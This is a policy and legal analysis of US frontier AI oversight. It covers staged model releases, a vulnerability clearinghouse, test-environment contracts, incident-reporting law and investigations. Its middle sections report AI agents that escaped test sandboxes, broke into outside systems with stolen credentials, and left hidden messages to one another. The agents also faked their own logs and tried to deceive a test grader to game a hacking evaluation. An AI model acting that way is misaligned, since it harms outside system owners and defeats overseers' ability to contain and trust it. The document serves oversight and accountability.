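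Both methods work only if users can't get round the restrictions. The June controls followed a report from Amazon that its researcher had found a jailbreak in Fable. The government said the jailbreak gave users abilities like those of Mythos, which would mean the staged release had partly failed, because ordinary customers could get abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If Anthropic was right, the weakness was real but added little to what attackers already had.

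The defenders' head start may also be short. In July the Commerce Department's testing centre judged that a Chinese open-weight model was about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February. A few months is enough to repair a browser or a widely used software library, but a hospital may need longer to replace an old scanner.

No federal law requires a developer to stage its releases, set rules for vetting users or monitor them afterwards. A developer can close a user's account under its contracts, and prosecutors can charge a user who commits a crime. A state can act if the developer breaks a promise it made in its framework.

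### Who gets to be a trusted partner

Under Executive Order 14409, the developer and the government choose trusted partners together, but the order doesn't specify what makes an organisation trustworthy, who may apply, or whether the government must explain a refusal.

In June, before it finished the framework, the administration had more say over who could use new models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to named companies and agencies after deciding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said this shouldn't become the long-term default. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

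When Commerce lifted the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with the government on releases of "future models". The last promise could give officials a continuing say in who gets Anthropic's models. Lutnick's summary doesn't cover what happens if the two sides disagree.

Early access to a model is worth money. If two companies sell security software to hospitals and only one becomes a trusted partner, that company can find flaws its competitor can't and advertise a model its competitor can't buy. An official could grant or deny access to reward a political ally or punish a company that has sued the administration. Without criteria for choosing partners, it would be hard for a rejected company to prove unfair treatment or for an honest official to disprove it.

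The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that an applicant maintains software used by many power companies and can keep the model secure. Officials may have good reasons to keep the list of partners secret, since spies would learn from it where to look for the model. Officials could still publish the criteria and give each rejected applicant written reasons.

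Leaving the choice entirely to developers would create a different problem, because they have a commercial reason to favour large customers. A small company that maintains one neglected piece of software might do more for public safety. Published criteria would also help with this problem if they applied to both sides of the choice.

### What section 2 asks of federal agencies

Staged access gives defenders time, and section 2 of the order is meant to help them use it. It gave the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise defending those systems. CISA had the same 30 days to issue directives for civilian agencies, expand its security services, and make tools easier for states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and says the tools could include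 covered frontier models "where appropriate".

The White House budget office had to look for existing grant money that could go to applicants developing AI tools that detect software flaws. The government's personnel office had 60 days to widen its hiring of security specialists.

On 10 June, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. According to CISA (2026), it requires federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly while deferring less dangerous ones. Agencies consider whether a system is exposed to outsiders, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. The most urgent repairs are due in as little as three calendar days, according to Bright Defense's *CISA BOD 26-04 Accelerates Federal Patching* (2026).

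This is the firmest duty from section 2, but it covers only federal civilian agencies' systems. The law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the directive doesn't apply to federal contractors, although agencies must check that their contracts let them comply. A private hospital can follow the directive voluntarily.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

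The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days late. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, using the government's existing powers and resources.

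AI models now find software flaws faster than people can sort the reports, and several researchers may report the same flaw. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse checks whether a reported flaw is real and removes duplicates. If a report meets CISA's conditions for coordinated disclosure, Gold Eagle opens a case in VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The software's maker can then prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. Gold Eagle is also meant to tell agencies and companies which patches to install first. CISA presents it as a supplement to private work on software flaws (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

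Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the program coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them. The experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) disagreed about its value. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said it was unnecessary because private companies were doing the work well and Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness. He would rather restore CISA's staff. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, thought a clearinghouse could provide "real value" but doubted that Carnegie Mellon's team had enough analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months for review.

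She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. In late November, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported an incident at the Treasury's financial crime bureau. The incident has no known link to Gold Eagle, but it shows that the department leading the clearinghouse is a target. At the time, the White House was reorganising its cyber structure after a change of leadership.

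Companies have legal reasons to hesitate before reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. A lawyer quoted in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) warned that a bank doing so could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection to companies that share threat information, but when Gold Eagle launched, Congress had authorised those protections only until 30 September 2026. Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised companies to check whether the act covered their participation and to consider protecting themselves by contract if it didn't.

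IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and the security company Chainguard created Athena, all to coordinate the repair of software flaws. California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program in August for state systems and critical infrastructure. Small utilities now have more places to ask for help, but they also have to work out which warnings to read first.

### Why hospitals, banks and utilities carry part of the burden

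A patch protects a hospital only after someone installs it. The developer can restrict its model, the clearinghouse can confirm the flaw and the software maker can write the patch, but the hospital has to find the affected machines, test the patch and schedule the downtime around patients. Some industrial equipment can't take a standard patch, so a utility may have to isolate it from the network instead.

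According to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers began exploiting a flaw. That average doesn't include the time operators need to install the patch.

Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) found that the launch announcement didn't specify which operators would see the findings, whether they would commit to installing patches, or how the programme would deal with their limited resources. The order's grant provision is for developing detection tools, so it doesn't guarantee operators such as rural hospitals any money for repairs.

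Large banks are in a better position than community banks, which may rely on an outside software supplier and have few security staff. Some large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports signs that the clearinghouse will focus on financial firms at first. In June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that an entirely voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk, and called the order a weaker version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change was a shorter deadline for setting up the clearinghouse, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

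Operators often have firmer legal duties than developers do. Federal health privacy law requires hospitals to protect electronic patient records, and bank supervisors examine banks' security. A developer may release a model that makes attacks cheaper without paying for any of the extra defence. It makes sense for operators to stay responsible for their own systems, because they know them best and attackers would use other tools anyway. But if the government wants small operators to repair flaws within days, it will have to pay for some of the work or make someone else pay.

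### When a contractor runs the test environment

The third task is to keep a model inside its test environment. A test of hacking ability needs realistic targets, and testers may use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Developers sometimes hire an outside company to build and run the environment. The knowledge needed to keep it safe is then split between the developer, which knows more about what the model can do, and the contractor, which knows how the network is set up.

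For example, a contract might require the contractor to disconnect the test network from the internet. If the contractor's employee leaves a connection open and the model reaches another company's computers, the contractor has broken the contract and the developer can seek compensation. The developer may also be at fault if it never asked for proof that the connection was closed, or didn't tell the contractor that the model had tried to leave earlier tests.

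The state duties stay with the developer even when it hires a contractor to run tests. California's SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, so a contractor that only runs tests has no duty under it to publish or follow a framework. If the developer promises isolated test networks in its framework and the contractor fails to isolate one, the Attorney General could seek a fine from the developer.

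A contract can require the contractor to cover the developer's losses. This gives the contractor a reason to be careful, but a small testing company may not have enough money or insurance to pay for serious damage. The contract also settles costs only between the two companies. If the damaged computers belong to someone else, that owner didn't sign the contract and usually can't enforce it, so a court may have to decide who pays.

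A careful contract would name who confirms that the network is closed before each test, who watches the model during the test, who keeps the records, and who can stop the test without asking permission. The power to stop matters most when the two companies want different things, such as when the contractor sees something odd but the developer needs results by morning. No federal law requires any of these terms. The White House Accord says controls should keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways, but it doesn't mention contractors.

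The same division arises when a government agency tests a model on its own systems. Executive Order 14409 calls for cybersecurity, confidentiality and protection against insiders when a developer gives the government access. Those terms protect the developer's property but don't expressly require the agency to contain the model. Unless the unpublished framework covers this, the developer and the agency have to settle it in their agreement before the test starts.

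## Reporting failures: who must be told, and when

In 2026, models from several developers got out of their test environments and into other people's computers. When this happens, the computers' owner may detect an intruder without knowing where it came from, and the developer may not notice anything. California was the only state with a law in force that required developers to report serious failures of frontier models, and its officials concluded that the law did not cover the year's best-known breach.

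### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

The timeline in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that the company's staff had seen several warning signs before its agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training runs reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
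| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert inside OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | A second alert led to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, told its maker the next day and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them |
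| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but nobody outside OpenAI could name the attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found the connection and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

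The agents ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets in Hugging Face's live system. According to OpenAI, they also obtained passwords and keys, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for the answers to the hacking test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Nine days after the intrusion began, and seven days after it ended, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were involved. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day.

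The longer delay came before that. On 26 May, agents used the exposed credentials of several Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was part of the July attack, but it was unauthorised use of other people's accounts. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how much the agents were communicating with one another.

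Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records OpenAI's description of its formal procedures for such events, which include escalation thresholds and on-call staff. The on-call staff reviewed the June alert but underestimated its seriousness. A legal deadline might not have helped, because such deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, and a company that misreads the evidence doesn't know it has discovered one.

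### The other breaches of 2026

OpenAI's agents also got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. In this case OpenAI noticed first, in August. The Australian government learned of this only when OpenAI told it on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI discovered it.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of tests and entered the systems of three outside organisations (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest case about three months later. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth case, and Meta announced one of its own in early August. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these disclosures to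 the Accord's wording about models that hack other systems in unintended ways.

In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had not disclosed it, so the public learned of it from journalists about four months later.

A list of disclosed breaches can't show which developer has the worst record, because a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made this point in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Meta followed about two weeks later.

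### How California's reporting duty works

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report is short. It gives the date of the incident, explains why the incident qualifies, describes it in plain language and states whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so an unfinished investigation does not justify missing the deadline.

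Developers file reports through an online portal that Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center also opens to the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from anyone else. It may share reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but doesn't have to. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's records law.

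SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. A developer could discover that its model had entered a hospital's network, file a confidential report with the state fifteen days later, and comply with this part of the law without telling the hospital.

### Was a report due on Hugging Face?

SB 53 covers only models above its computing threshold. The two models involved in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release, probably both exceed it. The prototype is not exempt because it was unreleased. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an event is a critical safety incident if it meets any one of four definitions.

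1. **Access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.** The breach injured nobody, so this clause doesn't apply. It wouldn't even cover a foreign state that copied the weights of the best American model, unless somebody was hurt as a result.
2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.** The agents' conduct fits, because the law's list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The scale doesn't fit, because no public account puts the harm to Hugging Face anywhere near the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
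3. **Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI lost control of the agents, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **A model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** This clause requires no injury, but it has two further conditions. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

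Only the fourth clause supports a serious argument for a report. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. They also got around the network controls meant to keep them off the internet. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's controls.

The exception for evaluations appears only in the fourth clause and covers only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure how well models could exploit flaws in assigned targets, and it describes the escape as unintended. An Anthropic researcher once challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The exception might well cover a test like that, at least until the model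 goes further than the researcher asked, as Mythos did.

The result therefore depends on whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. One could argue that it did, because the agents broke into a technology company's live systems without a person directing them, and OpenAI (2026) itself called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". But the agents had a narrow goal, getting the answers to a test, and they caused far less than a billion dollars in damage.

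Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That reading is defensible, but the statute doesn't clearly require it. Detailed evidence of deception became public only 16 days later, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their analysis. A cautious company would have filed a report, since filing takes little effort and the office keeps reports confidential.

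If a report was due, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to file it. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a developer has "discovered" an incident when it sees the first signs or only when it understands them. The deadline was 4 August if the count began when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, but 20 July if it began on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over the internal service. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July contained much of the information required on the form, but publishing a statement doesn't count as filing a report.

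### Other deadlines, and whom they protect

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's. New York modelled its amended act on California's, so the shorter deadline doesn't by itself mean that the law covers more kinds of incident. Illinois also requires reporting, with a different deadline from California's.

Other reporting laws are older or broader, and most put the duty on the organisation whose systems or data an intruder reached. Every state has a data-breach law that requires companies to tell people when someone takes certain personal information about them. California's law generally gives companies 30 days from discovering the breach. It would have required Hugging Face to notify Californians if the agents had taken protected information about them, such as account names together with passwords, but not if the agents took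 only source code and test answers. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken customer data.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The requirement takes effect only through a final CISA rule, which also determines which organisations it covers. Infosecurity Magazine reported at the end of September 2026 that operators were still preparing for the new rules.

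Under CIRCIA, the government would learn of an attack quickly, but not necessarily who was behind it. If the law had applied to Hugging Face, the report would have been due by 19 July at the latest. On that day, nobody at Hugging Face or OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The Attorney General can delay disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was listed in July 2026, so neither had to file. The rule does apply to Google's parent, Alphabet, and to Meta, but it concerns incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information. If a listed developer's model damaged a small hospital but not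 the developer's own systems, the developer might have nothing to disclose under this rule.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Time allowed | Date for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | 4 August, if the fourth clause applied |
| RAISE Act | Developer tells New York State | 72 hours, from 2027 | 23 July, if the act had been in force and covered the breach |
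| California's data-breach law | Company holding the data tells affected residents | 30 days from discovery | 15 August at the latest, if the agents took protected personal information |
| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisation tells CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief, once the final rule applies | 19 July at the latest, if the rule had applied to Hugging Face |
| Securities rule | Listed company tells investors | Four business days after finding the incident material | 24 July, if OpenAI had been listed and found it material on 20 July |

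OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July would have come before most of these dates. The Medicare case looks worse, because even if OpenAI discovered the access as late as 31 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 3 September, a week before it told Australia. OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit only if it discovered the access on 26 August or later. These are only comparisons, because California's law requires developers to report to the state and gives foreign governments no right to a warning.

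### Why the definitions miss failures inside tests

Legislators wrote SB 53's definition of a reportable incident with stolen weights and injured people in mind. The breaches of 2026 instead began in tests, often with models that no customer could use, and damaged computer systems rather than people. Three of the definition's four clauses require injury or enormous loss, and the fourth requires proof that a catastrophe has become more likely. Developers can therefore have many near misses without having to report any of them to the state.

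A federal law could have the same problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the reporting duty in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would exclude structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

There are good reasons for a high threshold. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a small state office would learn little from thousands of reports about models that failed a test safely inside a closed system. Companies might also choose easier tests if they had to report every failure. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

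But the law could require companies to report misbehavior only when a model gets outside its test environment. Until then the misbehavior is a test result. Once the model enters a computer whose owner never agreed to take part, it has created a problem for someone outside the company, whatever the purpose of the test. Federal aviation rules similarly require airlines to report certain serious incidents immediately, such as a fire in flight, even if everyone lands unharmed, because investigators want to find the fault before it kills anyone.

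OpenAI has partly moved towards this position. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face breach well. But with monitoring alone, only the developer would learn of such conduct, so the legislature would also need to add it to the definition of a reportable incident.

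State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, even if no one was injured. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about scale. Wiener's claim is plausible, but a court might not have agreed.

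Newsom's office says California designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. Each year the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to take that up themselves. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, Ziosi (2026) writes that California still has to ensure sufficient reporting of serious incidents, and expects incidents to become more frequent as models improve.

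The Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify as a critical safety incident, so its first yearly report on such incidents, due in January, may contain little about the events that worried legislators most. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. An empty report wouldn't settle that, because it would look the same whether companies had no incidents or had failed to report them.

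### What the Super Intelligence Force wants to know

The Super Intelligence Force has asked for more than California requires. According to Stan, the reporting system that Emil Michael is to build should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. That would include a jailbreak that injured nobody, and presumably the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted during a test. In October the force's leaders also warned companies against "inadequate corrective action", so they expect developers to fix faults as well as report them.

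The force has no statutory powers, so it can only request this, and a developer that reported late wouldn't be breaking a rule. The October warning against "delayed notification" also set no deadline. A developer that discovers a breach can't tell from it whether the government expects a call that evening or a full account the following month.

The request to report jailbreaks needs a threshold too. Users constantly find ways around a model's refusals, and most of these jailbreaks are trivial. Collecting them all could make the few that matter hard to find. A workable threshold might require reports of any jailbreak that unlocks a function the developer had reserved for vetted users, and of any access to an outsider's computer.

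Developers may also worry about who reads their reports, since one of the force's vice chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate developers. Pilots can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally agrees not to use those reports to punish them. A similar arrangement might bring in more early warnings about AI. It would need limits, because a developer shouldn't be able to escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it first.

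For now, developers choose whom to tell. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Telling the FBI may be the right first step, but it doesn't ensure that the testing centre, the state or other possible victims hear about the breach.

### When employees are the ones to report

If a company misjudges a failure or keeps quiet about it, outsiders may depend on its employees to report it. Employees protected from retaliation by SB 53 can ask a court for a quick temporary order, for example to stop a dismissal while their lawsuit continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

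The protection has gaps. Suppose an OpenAI engineer saw the alert of 27 June and thought someone outside the company should know.

The law covers only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so whether it covers the engineer depends first on their job. A security specialist on call probably qualifies, but the person who maintains the software service might not. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts covered every employee, as well as contractors, board members and officers, until a final amendment narrowed the list. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so the amendment left out many of the people best placed to notice a failure. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that outside evaluators get no protection either. A testing contractor's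 employee who discovers an open internet connection therefore can't rely on this law.

The engineer's legal protection also depends on whom they tell. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not a warning to Hugging Face or a journalist. It also does not cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports.

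Finally, the engineer needs reasonable cause to suspect a violation of SB 53 or a danger of catastrophe. In late June the engineer might have known only that agents were exchanging messages and scanning the research network, and would have struggled to connect that to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The whistleblower chapter defines incidents a little more broadly than the reporting chapter, since it includes theft of model weights that damages property, but its threshold for catastrophe is just as high.

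California's general whistleblower law may fill some of these gaps. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about something they reasonably believe breaks a state or federal law. SB 53 leaves that law in place and bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. An employee who knew agents were using other people's credentials could argue that this looked like illegal computer access, even if prosecutors later decided nobody had intended it. The employee would have weaker protection if the behaviour was dangerous but probably legal, as a failure inside a closed test usually is.

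Employees in other states depend on the protection that their own state's laws and existing federal laws provide. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a specific federal rule. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill went to a House committee in May 2025 and that the committee has not yet held a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it.

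## Investigating failures: invited evaluators, the FTC, attorneys general and Congress

After a failure is reported, someone still has to find out why it happened. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose the outsiders who first examined its records, and it set the limits of their work. Federal and state officials have since opened their own inquiries and can demand evidence that OpenAI didn't offer. Their main job is to decide whether a company broke the law, not to determine why the agents escaped or how another developer could prevent the same thing.

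### The inquiry OpenAI arranged

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint report. OpenAI had also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help its outside lawyers and validate key findings. Companies often hire forensic experts through their lawyers so they can argue that the results are legally privileged, though courts sometimes disagree.

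Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of the METR and Redwood work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to answer seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Two METR employees and one from Redwood then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the evidence with OpenAI's models.

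OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators questioned how complete this selection was, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They revised their report significantly as the evidence grew, so a two-day inquiry would have produced a poorer account.

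Several things remained out of reach:

- OpenAI had locked away the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators couldn't test how it would behave in other circumstances.
- They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.
- The agreement excluded the earlier escapes during training and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.
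- It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. Nobody on the team was there to ask why on-call staff had let the test continue in June.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text except the scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls during editing, but they stand by their findings. Evaluators can therefore feel some of the same pressure as paid auditors even when they receive no fee.

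A reader's comment on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI gave the team far more data than it had first planned. But OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit, and the investigators could only have said so.

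### What the investigators found

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag" as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

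About 1,200 agents used this message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided the work and sometimes took orders from one another. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include a transcript check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

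The investigators didn't have time to read so many long transcripts by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Its reports tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they described, and one played down a plainly deceptive act. The investigators didn't catch the model lying but can't rule that out. The agents had also faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. The main facts, such as that the message board existed and the attack happened, don't depend on the model's judgement, but the details about motive are less certain.

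### Where the two reports differ

The reports describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that the agents were searching for datasets and solutions to help them complete their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about the grader than about stealing answers. OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions both motives. The difference matters for prevention because a developer can hide a test's answers much more easily than it can stop a model from reasoning about how it will be graded.

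OpenAI's account also covers a longer period, from May until after the takeover of its own systems on 19 July. Some of the agents involved that day ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than seven weeks after the takeover. A customer might reasonably want an independent opinion on whether the two models shared faults, but METR and Redwood had agreed not to look beyond 13 July.

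Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's repairs in early July erased the messages on an earlier board, and they saw only one transcript from before then. OpenAI says in its technical report that it preserved the storage of the system it took offline. Both statements can be true if the live service lost the messages but a copy survived, and an investigator with legal powers would ask for that copy.

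OpenAI supplied the explanation of how the agents came to behave this way. Its staff reviewed old training records and found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. METR had argued for outside investigation of this question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants independent researchers to trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but it got six days on a narrower set of questions.

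### How a safety promise can become enforceable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a company without being invited. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. Under the test described in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

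A voluntary pledge can acquire legal force when a company makes it to customers. If a developer tells customers that outside biologists test every model and then skips the tests, the FTC can charge it with deception, even though no federal law requires the tests. The commission has treated broken privacy promises this way for more than two decades. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an FTC order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

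The Facebook case also shows why section 5 is a slow remedy. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. It usually obtains an order about the company's future conduct, and the large penalties come only if the company breaks it.

Proving deception would also be harder with a safety framework than with a privacy policy. A developer could argue that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot after reading its framework. That argument would be weaker if a bank or hospital had bought the model partly because of the developer's safety claims. Vague wording protects the developer, as it does under California's law. A specific public statement is much riskier. If a company announced that it had hired an external auditor when it hadn't, the FTC would have a fairly simple case.

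In July the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers for ideological reasons. The commission argues that such steering may conflict with what companies say or imply about their products. Although the proposal isn't about safety, the commission could apply the same reasoning to a developer that advertises its agents as safe while knowing that they ignore their limits.

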